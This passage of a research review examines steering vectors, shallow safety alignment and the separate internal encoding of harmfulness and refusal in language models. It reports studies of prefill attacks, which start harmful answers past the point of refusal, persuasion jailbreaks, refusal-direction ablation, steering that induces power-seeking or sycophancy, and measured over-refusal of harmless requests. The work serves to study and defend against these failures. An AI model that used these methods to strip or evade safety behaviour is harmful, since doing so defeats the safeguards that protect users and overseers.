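and recorded how much m changed when they added the steering vector. On average m rose, but for about a third of the test questions it fell, so steering made the intended answer less likely. The share of questions that backfired in this way ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

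Behaviours with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer backfires. The same was true of behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering vector. The measure of separation was

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. It expresses the distance between the two groups as a multiple of their typical spread.

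Part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from how the steering vector is calculated. If the individual differences are about equally long, a behaviour with low agreement gets a shorter vector, which gives a weaker push. But a shorter vector shouldn't push the wrong way, so the link between low agreement and backfires is better evidence that the geometry matters.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and behaviours, examined several other predictors. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, those ratios would mean an agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. The vectors for more steerable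 behaviours also reached a stable direction after fewer examples. The lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about as much for every behaviour, so Braun attributed unreliable steering to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent lengths.

Braun also measured separation along directions chosen by two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Both separated the positive and negative activations almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is unsurprising, since there were only 1,000 activations with about 4,000 entries each. The d′ values from linear discriminant analysis did not correlate significantly with those along the steering vector, so a behaviour could be poorly separated on one measure but not on the other.

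A bigger problem is that directional agreement depends on the format of the prompts. Braun made steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions increased directional agreement, probably because they gave every prompt much the same extra text, but they didn't make steering more reliable. For each type of prompt, steering still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. Directional agreement can therefore help to rank behaviours when the prompts have the same format, but a developer can raise it by changing the format without making steering more reliable. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement and steerability may both depend on whether the model has a coherent direction for the behaviour.

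### Testing the prediction on six more models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a broader test on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26 datasets about personas, 5 about truth and 7 about safety. It defines steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the average m at different values of λ.

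Besides directional agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides |s|² by the total variance of the positive and negative activations. They also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the differences can vary. The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

| Measure | All datasets | Safety datasets | Persona datasets |
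|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.40 to 0.62 | −0.29 to −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation in steerability, and a correlation of 0.82 accounts for about 67%, which is strong for such simple measures. Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between layers. But when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layer, the correlations across all models were still 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.68 for agreement. Intrinsic dimension was a poor predictor, and its correlation changed sign between the safety and persona datasets.

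The signal-to-noise ratio also has a built-in link with steerability, because its numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore tested the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either part alone in all but one of the models.

They then built artificial activations to test what the measures detect. Each activation was the sum of a known target direction and between 20 and 120 other directions, in random amounts. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 with how well the steering vector matched the target direction. High agreement thus suggests that averaging has found the right direction. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the model may have no single direction for the behaviour, or the prompts may be too noisy to reveal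 one.

### Where the predictions weaken

The studies by Braun and colleagues and by Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions, but people mostly use language models to write text. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to deception, and had another model score its written answers. Behaviours with a larger gap between their positive and negative examples were no easier to steer (r = −0.045).

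This result gives a reason to doubt that predictions from multiple-choice tests will hold for ordinary text. It doesn't refute the other results, because Bas and Novak measured only the size of the gap, not spread or direction. Their measure is also unclear, since they describe the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores.

A prediction that holds for a behaviour overall may also fail for a single prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of prompts steered towards the same concept. It found almost no relationship between how similar two prompts' activation differences were and how similar a steering strength they needed before the concept appeared in the output (r = −0.034).

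Gao and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in two dimensions. A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be the third concept alone or a mixture of the first two. The same steering vector may help in one case and interfere in the other, and we can't tell from the difference which case applies. If this is right, an auditor could estimate how steerable a behaviour is overall but not predict which prompts steering will fail on.

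For refusal, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found a weaker signal that requires only weights (*Look Before You Steer*). They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction related to refusal, they looked for the smallest multiple that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

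Crowded directions, those with many close neighbours in the dictionary, needed less force to change refusals. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. The rank correlation between crowding and the force required was strongest in Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55, and was between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. It vanished in the deepest layer they tested in the smaller Gemma 2 model. In Qwen3 8B, crowding predicted whether a direction could change refusals at all, but not how much force it needed. The keyword test for refusals missed over 40% of them, which probably weakened the correlations.

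### Easy to steer does not mean well behaved

All of these studies predict how a model responds to steering, whereas a safety auditor wants to know what it does without steering. Suppose the average m for one behaviour is −3, −2 and −1 at multipliers λ of −1, 0 and 1, and for another it is 1, 2 and 3. Both slopes are 1, so the behaviours are equally steerable. But without steering (λ = 0), the average m is −2 for the first behaviour and 2 for the second, so the model tends away from the first and towards the second.

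Even the strong correlations on the safety datasets are with how far a vector moves the model towards the safe answer, not with how often the model chooses that answer without steering. A coherent direction can also make a model easier to misuse. Bas and Novak found that hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the easiest behaviours to induce, and that steering raised the hallucination score by over 60 points more than prompting did. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing one direction from models that reliably refused plain harmful requests.

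Directional agreement supports a limited version of the link between geometry and behaviour. When examples of a behaviour point in different directions, a single vector controls that behaviour poorly. But measuring steerability can't show whether the unsteered model also behaves badly in those cases.

### Compressed representations in image classifiers

Work on image classifiers comes closer to predicting failures in the unmodified representations. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs they could measure using only familiar data. They compared these signs to cholesterol levels, which doctors linked to heart disease before understanding the biology.

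They trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied the learning rate, weight decay, optimisation method and random seed. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on its training images and between 88% and 95% on held-out images of the same classes. They then measured the geometry of the activations just before the final classification step, using only CIFAR-10 images.

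To test the networks on unseen classes, they kept the trained weights fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to the activations, using labelled images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy shows how well the network's existing representations distinguish new kinds of object. This accuracy varied widely, even between networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The geometric measures treat the activations for each class as a cloud of points. If someone projects two clouds into a small number of random dimensions, they may overlap. The critical dimension N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half the time, so a low N means that the network separates its classes well. Chou and colleagues use a formula that breaks N into parts:

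N = (P × D) / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, with more weight on the points that matter most for drawing a boundary. The effective radius R measures how widely the points in a class spread relative to its centre. The effective utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the variation within a class inefficiently. It approaches 0 as the class collapses to a single point.

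Suppose two classes have D = 12, Ψ = 0.96 and R = 1. Then N = 24 / (0.96 × 2) = 12.5. If further training lowers D to 9 and Ψ to 0.90 but leaves R unchanged, N falls to 18 / (0.90 × 2) = 10. By this measure, the network separates the familiar classes better than before.

Yet lower D and lower Ψ were consistently associated with worse accuracy on unseen classes, while accuracy on familiar images predicted it only weakly and inconsistently. Chou and colleagues suggest that over-compressed networks rely on too few features. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them may do well on typical photographs but fail on a cow at the beach. If the network has discarded most features that its original classes didn't need, a new classifier has fewer features for distinguishing unseen classes.

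This complicates the idea that irregular geometry is a sign of poor learning, because the warning sign here was a representation that had become too compact and uniform. A language model trained on a narrow range of harmful requests might also represent them as a tight, regular cluster and still mishandle a new type of request. These experiments didn't test that possibility, but it is a reason for auditors not to assume that more regular geometry is always safer.

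Whether a higher value of the measure is better also depends on the outcome being predicted. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested manifold capacity, which is 2/N for two classes, on their language models. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.47 and 0.76, so behaviours with more separable activations tended to be easier to steer. In the image classifiers, stronger compression can raise capacity while making the representations less useful for new classes.

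### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then tested the warning signs on networks that other people had trained. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that whichever set had the higher D and Ψ would do better on nine other image datasets, again with a new linear classifier for each.

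For example, the older weights for the large version of MobileNet V3 had an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 10.06 and 0.924 for the newer ones. The newer weights were more accurate on ImageNet, but the older ones did better on seven of the nine other datasets.

Across the 14 architectures for which D and Ψ gave a clear result, 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but this comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the geometric measures. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and the published accuracies imply that always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%).

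A wide version of ResNet is therefore especially informative, because it was the only architecture for which the geometry favoured the newer weights. The prediction was right on eight of the nine datasets, which is encouraging but only a single case. The measures did badly on the larger vision transformers, whose architecture is the closest to that of language models. They were right on four of the nine datasets for one of these models and on one of the nine for the largest.

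The warning signs have other limits. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on images of familiar classes corrupted by noise, altered brightness or other changes, ordinary accuracy best predicted performance, and compression no longer had the same relationship with it. Untrained networks have a high effective dimension but generalise poorly, so a high value is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the original task. The advantage of the older weights also disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole network on the new data.

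### What does not carry over to language models

Chou and colleagues calculated one set of measures for each network and used it to choose between networks. A developer looking for weak safety training needs to find the weak topics within a single model, and a low average dimension would not show whether the model mishandles requests about fraud, weapons or something else. The researchers also did not measure how much training each image class had received, so their study offers no evidence that a lack of data caused the compression.

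An image classifier's final decision depends on a linear readout of the layer the researchers examined. But a language model produces a refusal or an answer over many tokens, after calculations in many layers. Chou and colleagues describe extending their approach to language as an open challenge. Bhattarai and Alhanai have since applied one of the measures to language models, but only to predict steerability.

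The geometric warning signs worked for unseen image classes but not for corrupted images. A new kind of harm resembles an unseen class in some ways, while a familiar harmful request in disguise is more like a corrupted image, so a measure that works on new topics might not detect weakness to rewording. The new classifiers were also trained on labelled examples of every unseen class, whereas a deployed language model gets no extra training before a user makes a new kind of request.

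### Telling apart explanations of the same failure

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, meets all three standards yet. They say researchers making claims about geometry must commit to a particular quantity, such as the angle between two subspaces, the intrinsic dimension or the distance between two groups of activations. Each quantity leads to a different prediction about when a model will fail.

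Even a measure that correlates with failure may not identify its cause. Lee and colleagues give the example of rank collapse, in which representations lose dimensions, and manifold shift, in which a whole set of representations moves. Both can fit the same pattern of failures, so a useful measure has to distinguish them.

The toy model of refusal refuses when the first coordinate of an activation exceeds 2. Its activations average (0, 0) for ordinary harmless requests and (4, 0) for ordinary harmful ones. Suppose harmful requests about fraud average (1, 3), so the model usually complies. Either a collapse or a shift could cause this failure. After a collapse, harmless questions about fraud might also average (1, 3), because the model no longer distinguishes them from harmful ones. They might instead average (−3, 3) after a shift, which moves the whole topic from its normal position but preserves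 the usual gap of 4.

In both cases, the harmful fraud requests have a projection of 1 onto the usual direction and a cosine of 0.32 with it, so neither measure distinguishes a collapse from a shift. The gap between harmful and harmless questions about fraud does, because it is 0 after the collapse and 4 after the shift. The distinction matters for repairing the model, which has to learn which fraud requests are harmful after a collapse, but already represents the difference after a shift and has to learn to act on it.

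## Later parts of a response: a direct attempt to locate incomplete safety training

Safety training can be incomplete for part of a response, just as it can be for a topic. A model might reliably open its reply to a harmful request with an apology, but have learned little about what to do once a reply has started to answer the request. Researchers can look for this kind of gap by comparing the model before and after safety training at each token position in the response.

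### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made this comparison for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each comes as a base model, which has had only pretraining, and as an aligned model, which has had post-training too. At every position, both versions give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Qi and colleagues measured how far the two sets of probabilities differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

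D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the models agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.8. If the figures are 74% and 26%, again reversed in the base model, D is about 0.5.

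They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and computed D at every token of the answers. D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had changed how the models began their answers, but once a harmful answer had started, the aligned models continued it much as the base models would.

In ordinary use, changing the opening of a response is nearly enough to prevent a harmful one. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training when the researchers made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from pretraining that a text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. This shortcut fails when a response is made to start with part of a harmful answer. The aligned Llama 2 went on to give a harmful response in 42% of cases when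 five tokens of such an answer were already in place, and in 57% when 40 were.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example responses don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. When a model trains on its own responses, it soon refuses from the first token, so it hardly ever produces a partly harmful response that training could penalise. They therefore trained the aligned Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, with responses that half the time began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The failure rate fell to 2.8% with the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place and 4.5% with the first 40, and D rose at later positions.

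Adding the missing kind of example changed the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that such examples matter. This result can't establish what the original safety training contained, because the training process for Llama 2 isn't public.

### Why later tokens might learn less

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, put the cause in the training process itself. Language models learn by reducing a loss,

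L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t. Each term produces a gradient, which sets how the weights change. Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken at later positions. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the calculations at early positions receive corrections from many terms of the sum.

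They give a formula for the size of the gradient at each position but report no measurements of it during safety training. Their argument is incomplete without these measurements, because the loss counts every position equally and a model uses the same weights at all positions. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients by position and found the largest at the first few tokens, but they were training an aligned model on harmful answers to see how quickly it lost its safety behaviour. An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so we would expect large gradients there. We can't infer from them how the model learned to be safe.

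Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since explained the weak signal differently, in terms of the base model's own confidence, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. A base model can already continue a refusal fairly well, so training has less to correct after the opening. The paper's proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the next token, but Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B didn't reach that level. Their average probability for the next token climbed steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. That would leave an average push of about 0.5, so the signal at later positions is weaker but far from absent.

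Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that reduces the expected harm of whole responses while keeping the model close to its base version. The training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If every response beginning "I cannot" is harmless and every response beginning "Sure, here" is harmful, the first words determine the harm and later tokens receive no signal. Young concludes that shallow safety is the best solution to this objective, so more data or longer training would not deepen it. Developers would need a different objective, such as one that penalises a failure to recover from a bad start.

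The explanations differ on what is incomplete. According to Bach and colleagues, training was moving later tokens in the right direction, but the training signal ran out before the change was complete. In Young's account, training met its objective, which didn't include recovery. Both imply that the model is under-trained at recovering, but only Bach and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to look for half-finished changes at later positions.

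### Base-favoured tokens

Bach and colleagues look for those half-finished changes in the vocabulary. They call a token v base-favoured at position t if

P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) > P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

and they treat such tokens as signs that safety training has not fully replaced the base model's preferences. These are not the under-trained vocabulary tokens that Land and Bartolo searched for, which a model has hardly seen. A base-favoured token can be as common as a comma.

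The detection algorithm runs the base model and the aligned model on the same request and partial response. For every token, it subtracts the aligned model's logit (the score used to compute the token's probability) from the base model's. It returns the k tokens with the largest differences.

Bach and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with harmful requests whose responses were made to start past the point of refusal. Over the first three positions, they counted 45 base-favoured tokens for the harmful requests and 30 for the ordinary instructions. From about the fifteenth position onwards, they counted 35 and 25. On harmful requests, the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They take the two declines as confirmation that safety training was incomplete at later positions.

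Few of the flagged tokens have an obvious connection to harm. The most frequent was an end-of-text marker, and the next most frequent were an opening bracket, line breaks and a quotation mark. Bach and colleagues infer that safety training alters a model's general style as well as its response to harm, and that the change in style is also incomplete.

### What the count measures

Probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one token, it must lower that of others. If the base and trained models assign different probabilities, at least one token is therefore base-favoured. Successful training can produce more base-favoured tokens than failed training, as an example with a vocabulary of four opening words shows.

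| Model | "Sure" | "Here" | "The" | "I" (as in "I cannot") | Base-favoured tokens | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Barely trained | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Thoroughly trained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3 | 2.1 |

The thoroughly trained model has three base-favoured tokens because it has learned to refuse, while the barely trained model has one, even though it would still comply most of the time.

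The real counts fit this pattern. They are highest over the first few tokens, where training changed the models most, and they fall as the divergence falls. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to contention between the two models' preferences and the lower later counts to a lack of training signal. On that explanation, the same measurement indicates strong training at one position and weak training at another, and an auditor can't tell which from the number alone. The gap between harmful and ordinary requests is just as ambiguous, since safety training should change responses to harmful requests more.

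The algorithm also returns k tokens at every position, however well trained the model is, so its output can never show that a position is sound. It is also unclear which tokens are counted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which thousands would normally satisfy the definition. Counts of 25 to 45 suggest a further cutoff, perhaps to the tokens most likely to come next, and a different cutoff would give different counts.

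Post-training teaches a model to converse and format its answers as well as to refuse, which probably explains much of the punctuation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) used a control that could separate these effects. Its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. Both the safety-trained model and a comparison model without the safety alignment diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout, because both had learned the new response format. The two trained models diverged from each other mainly around the decision whether to answer. Bach and colleagues compared an aligned model only with its base, so formatting could account for a large share of their counts.

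Bach and colleagues may not have compared the aligned model with its own base model. Their text lists Llama 3.1 8B as the base model for the counts and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists these as separate releases, from July and April 2024 respectively, so some base-favoured tokens could reflect changes between releases. This may be an error in the text, since they list properly matched pairs for the repair. But the conference version published in March 2026, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, lists the same pair for the counts.

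A matched pair of models was easy to obtain. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) computed similar differences in probability between Qwen2.5 7B and its instruct version, but for the opposite purpose, to find the tokens on which safe responses depend.

### Exaggerating the difference during generation

Bach and colleagues also tested whether acting on the flagged tokens makes a model safer. As the aligned model wrote each token, they subtracted a penalty from the logit of every base-favoured token:

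penalty(v) = α × (base logit of v − aligned logit of v),

where α sets the strength. Suppose a model can either continue a harmful answer or refuse, and that refusing has a logit of 0 in both versions. Continuing has a logit of 4 in the base model and 2 in the aligned one, which gives it a probability of 98% in the first and 88% in the second. With α = 2, the penalty is 4, the logit for continuing falls to −2, and its probability drops to 12%. The aligned model had moved only slightly towards refusal, but exaggerating that movement was enough to tip the balance.

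In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the penalty cut the rate of harmful responses from 47.5% to 0.2% when responses began after the point where the model would normally refuse. Most scores on general tests changed by about a point or less, though the score for recognising toxic statements fell by nearly five points.

The result suggests that the aligned model still differs from its base model in a useful direction after it has missed the chance to refuse at the start. It doesn't show that the flagged tokens mark unfinished training, because exaggerating a difference can work whether or not the training behind it was complete. Bach and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens. A fair comparison would penalise tokens that were as likely to come next as the flagged ones, since most tokens in a vocabulary have almost no chance of appearing and penalising them would have little effect.

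They also point out that the penalty kept the divergence from the base model high throughout the response, at between 10 and 6. But a penalty that pushes the model away from its base will almost automatically raise the divergence. Young warns against treating late divergence as evidence of safety in any case. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, training aimed at the first few tokens can alter later ones in ways unrelated to harm. Young recommends instead measuring the chance that a model returns to a refusal at each position. Researchers still use divergence, however. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, cites high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts, and low divergence on general ones, as evidence that its training extends beyond the first few tokens.

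### Does the repair confirm the diagnosis?

Running two models at once is expensive, so Bach and colleagues built the correction into training. Using 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, they penalised the squared logits of the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position. They also trained the model to imitate a teacher whose logits were

1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base,

which exaggerates the difference between the two models across the whole vocabulary. Mathematics problems in the training mix helped to preserve general ability. They then tested the models on 384 harmful requests from a different collection, again with responses made to begin past the point of refusal.

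| Model | Harmful responses before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general tests fell by at most 1.2 points. In Qwen3, the number of responses that were safe and included explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384.

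The repair clearly works, though Qwen2.5 still failed almost half the time. But it might have worked just as well without the flagged tokens. On Llama 2, Bach and colleagues also tried Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, which don't involve flagging tokens. These cut the failure rate from 23.0% to 0.8%, while the full method cut it to 0.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also strengthened later positions without flagging tokens, by changing the training curriculum. At positions 20 to 100, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models.

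Bach and colleagues report that exaggerating the aligned model's logits improved robustness, so some of the gain may come from imitating the teacher. This makes it even harder to attribute the gain to the flagged tokens. They don't report a run with the teacher alone or one with the penalty applied to randomly chosen tokens, and both would be needed to separate the two effects.

After the repair, the models were safer, but base-favoured tokens had become more frequent in all four. Bach and colleagues read this increase as proof that the penalty had reached its targets, and lowering a token's logit in the aligned model does widen its gap from the base model. But if these tokens marked unfinished learning, finishing it should have left fewer of them.

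Another of their experiments points to the same weakness. They trained aligned models on ordinary instructions, which eroded the models' safety, and then tried to restore it. Before looking for base-favoured tokens, they had to bring each model back towards its original aligned version, because the ordinary training had produced differences that could interfere with detection. The method therefore can't distinguish a gap in safety training from other effects of training, which are common in ordinary post-training.

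### Activations late in a response

Base-favoured tokens are defined by output probabilities, so even a reliable count of them would not directly measure irregularities in a model's internal representations. An auditor also needs the base model to identify these tokens, and developers of closed models don't usually release it.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) paused a model partway through a response and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe on the activations at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, in models from several families. The distinction became clearer as the response went on.

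Inserting the marker could also bring back refusals without more training. At intervals, Zhang and colleagues copied the response so far, added the marker and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the researchers stopped the original response. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, but with this method it refused over 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. By comparison, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues refused only 58% of requests from one collection after 500 tokens. The harmful openings in its training were at most about 100 tokens long.

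These models had evidently learned to recognise harm and refuse it, but they could not reliably do so in the middle of a response. This is evidence against the idea that safety training never affected later parts of a response, though it is consistent with the models having had too little practice at recovering partway through.

At ordinary tokens, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless conversations became more mixed as the response grew longer. They measured this in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token the model had written. This result is closer to what the hypothesis predicts, since the separation weakens in the part of a response where refusals fail. But the comparison used activations reduced to two dimensions, which can hide a separation that exists in the full space, and they didn't vary the amount of safety training. An auditor who probed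 only the last written token might report a break in the model's representation of harm, even though the representation is intact at the inserted marker.

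## Harmful requests that are recognised but not refused

Zhang and colleagues found that a model can have a clear internal signal of harm while it continues a harmful answer. A similar mismatch can occur before the answer begins, if the model represents a request strongly as harmful but only weakly as something to refuse. An auditor could look for that mismatch without waiting for the model to misbehave.

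### Two signals at two tokens

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply should start. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model may stop refusing a request if these tokens are missing, which suggested that processing after the end of the request affects refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template.

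Models usually refuse harmful requests, so ordinary examples can't show whether an activation reflects the harmfulness of a request or the model's decision to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at requests that the model had wrongly answered or refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests were nearer to the centre of a cluster of refused harmful requests or to that of a cluster of answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay nearer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay nearer to the harmless one. At the end of the chat template the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

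The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the one Arditi and colleagues took from the tokens after the request. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The model answered "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb. Reversing the harmfulness direction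 changed this answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to answer "Certainly" in the bomb example. It seems instead to promote refusal words, whatever the question. The test has a weakness, because "No" is an answer to the question here, not a refusal to respond. The evidence about the harmfulness direction is better, since adding and reversing it moved the model's judgment in opposite ways.

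In some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses only the harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

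### What an intact harmfulness signal says about training

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested a similar idea on 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its refusal direction removed. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

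The base models did almost as well, with a gap of at most 0.013 between the best and worst version in each family. They had received no safety training, so pretraining already provides a clear harmfulness signal, and finding one can't be evidence that safety training succeeded. An auditor looking for gaps in post-training has to examine the refusal signal, or the link between the harmfulness and refusal signals.

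A different drawback of the refusal signal is that it gives little advance warning. It is measured at the end of the template, when the model is about to write its first word. If a harmful request's activation lies among those of answered requests at that point, that is nearly the same as the model failing to refuse.

Checking the positions of requests in the model's internal representations may also miss some errors. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the template, harmless requests the model wrongly refused lay near the cluster of refused requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), however, such requests overlapped with the harmless requests the model answered, at the layer that best separated answered harmless requests from refused harmful ones. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so the direction did affect behaviour,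 but a check of positions at that layer would not have revealed the needless refusals.

### Where harmfulness and refusal come apart

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the comparison to the model's replies. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. From 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, they took a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. For the reply, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and computed

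harmfulness in the reply = average(harmful answers) − average(harmless answers),

refusal in the reply = average(refusals) − average(harmful answers).

The models would not normally give harmful answers to these prompts, so the researchers obtained them by removing the refusal direction.

In Llama, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply are still similar, as are the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions.

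Qwen has no such peak in its middle layers. In the prompt, the cosine between its harmfulness and refusal directions is only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network and rises near the end. In the reply, however, the cosine is higher in Qwen than in Llama (0.69 against 0.27 at layer 27). Chua and colleagues also compared five model families at one layer each and counted Qwen among those whose prompt directions are most entangled, which is hard to reconcile with the low cosines they report for it elsewhere.

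Both models refuse most plain harmful requests, so a low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is not a defect. However, it allows a failure in which a request has a large projection onto the harmfulness direction but a small one onto the refusal direction. This couldn't happen if the directions coincided.

### Which signal each disguise removes

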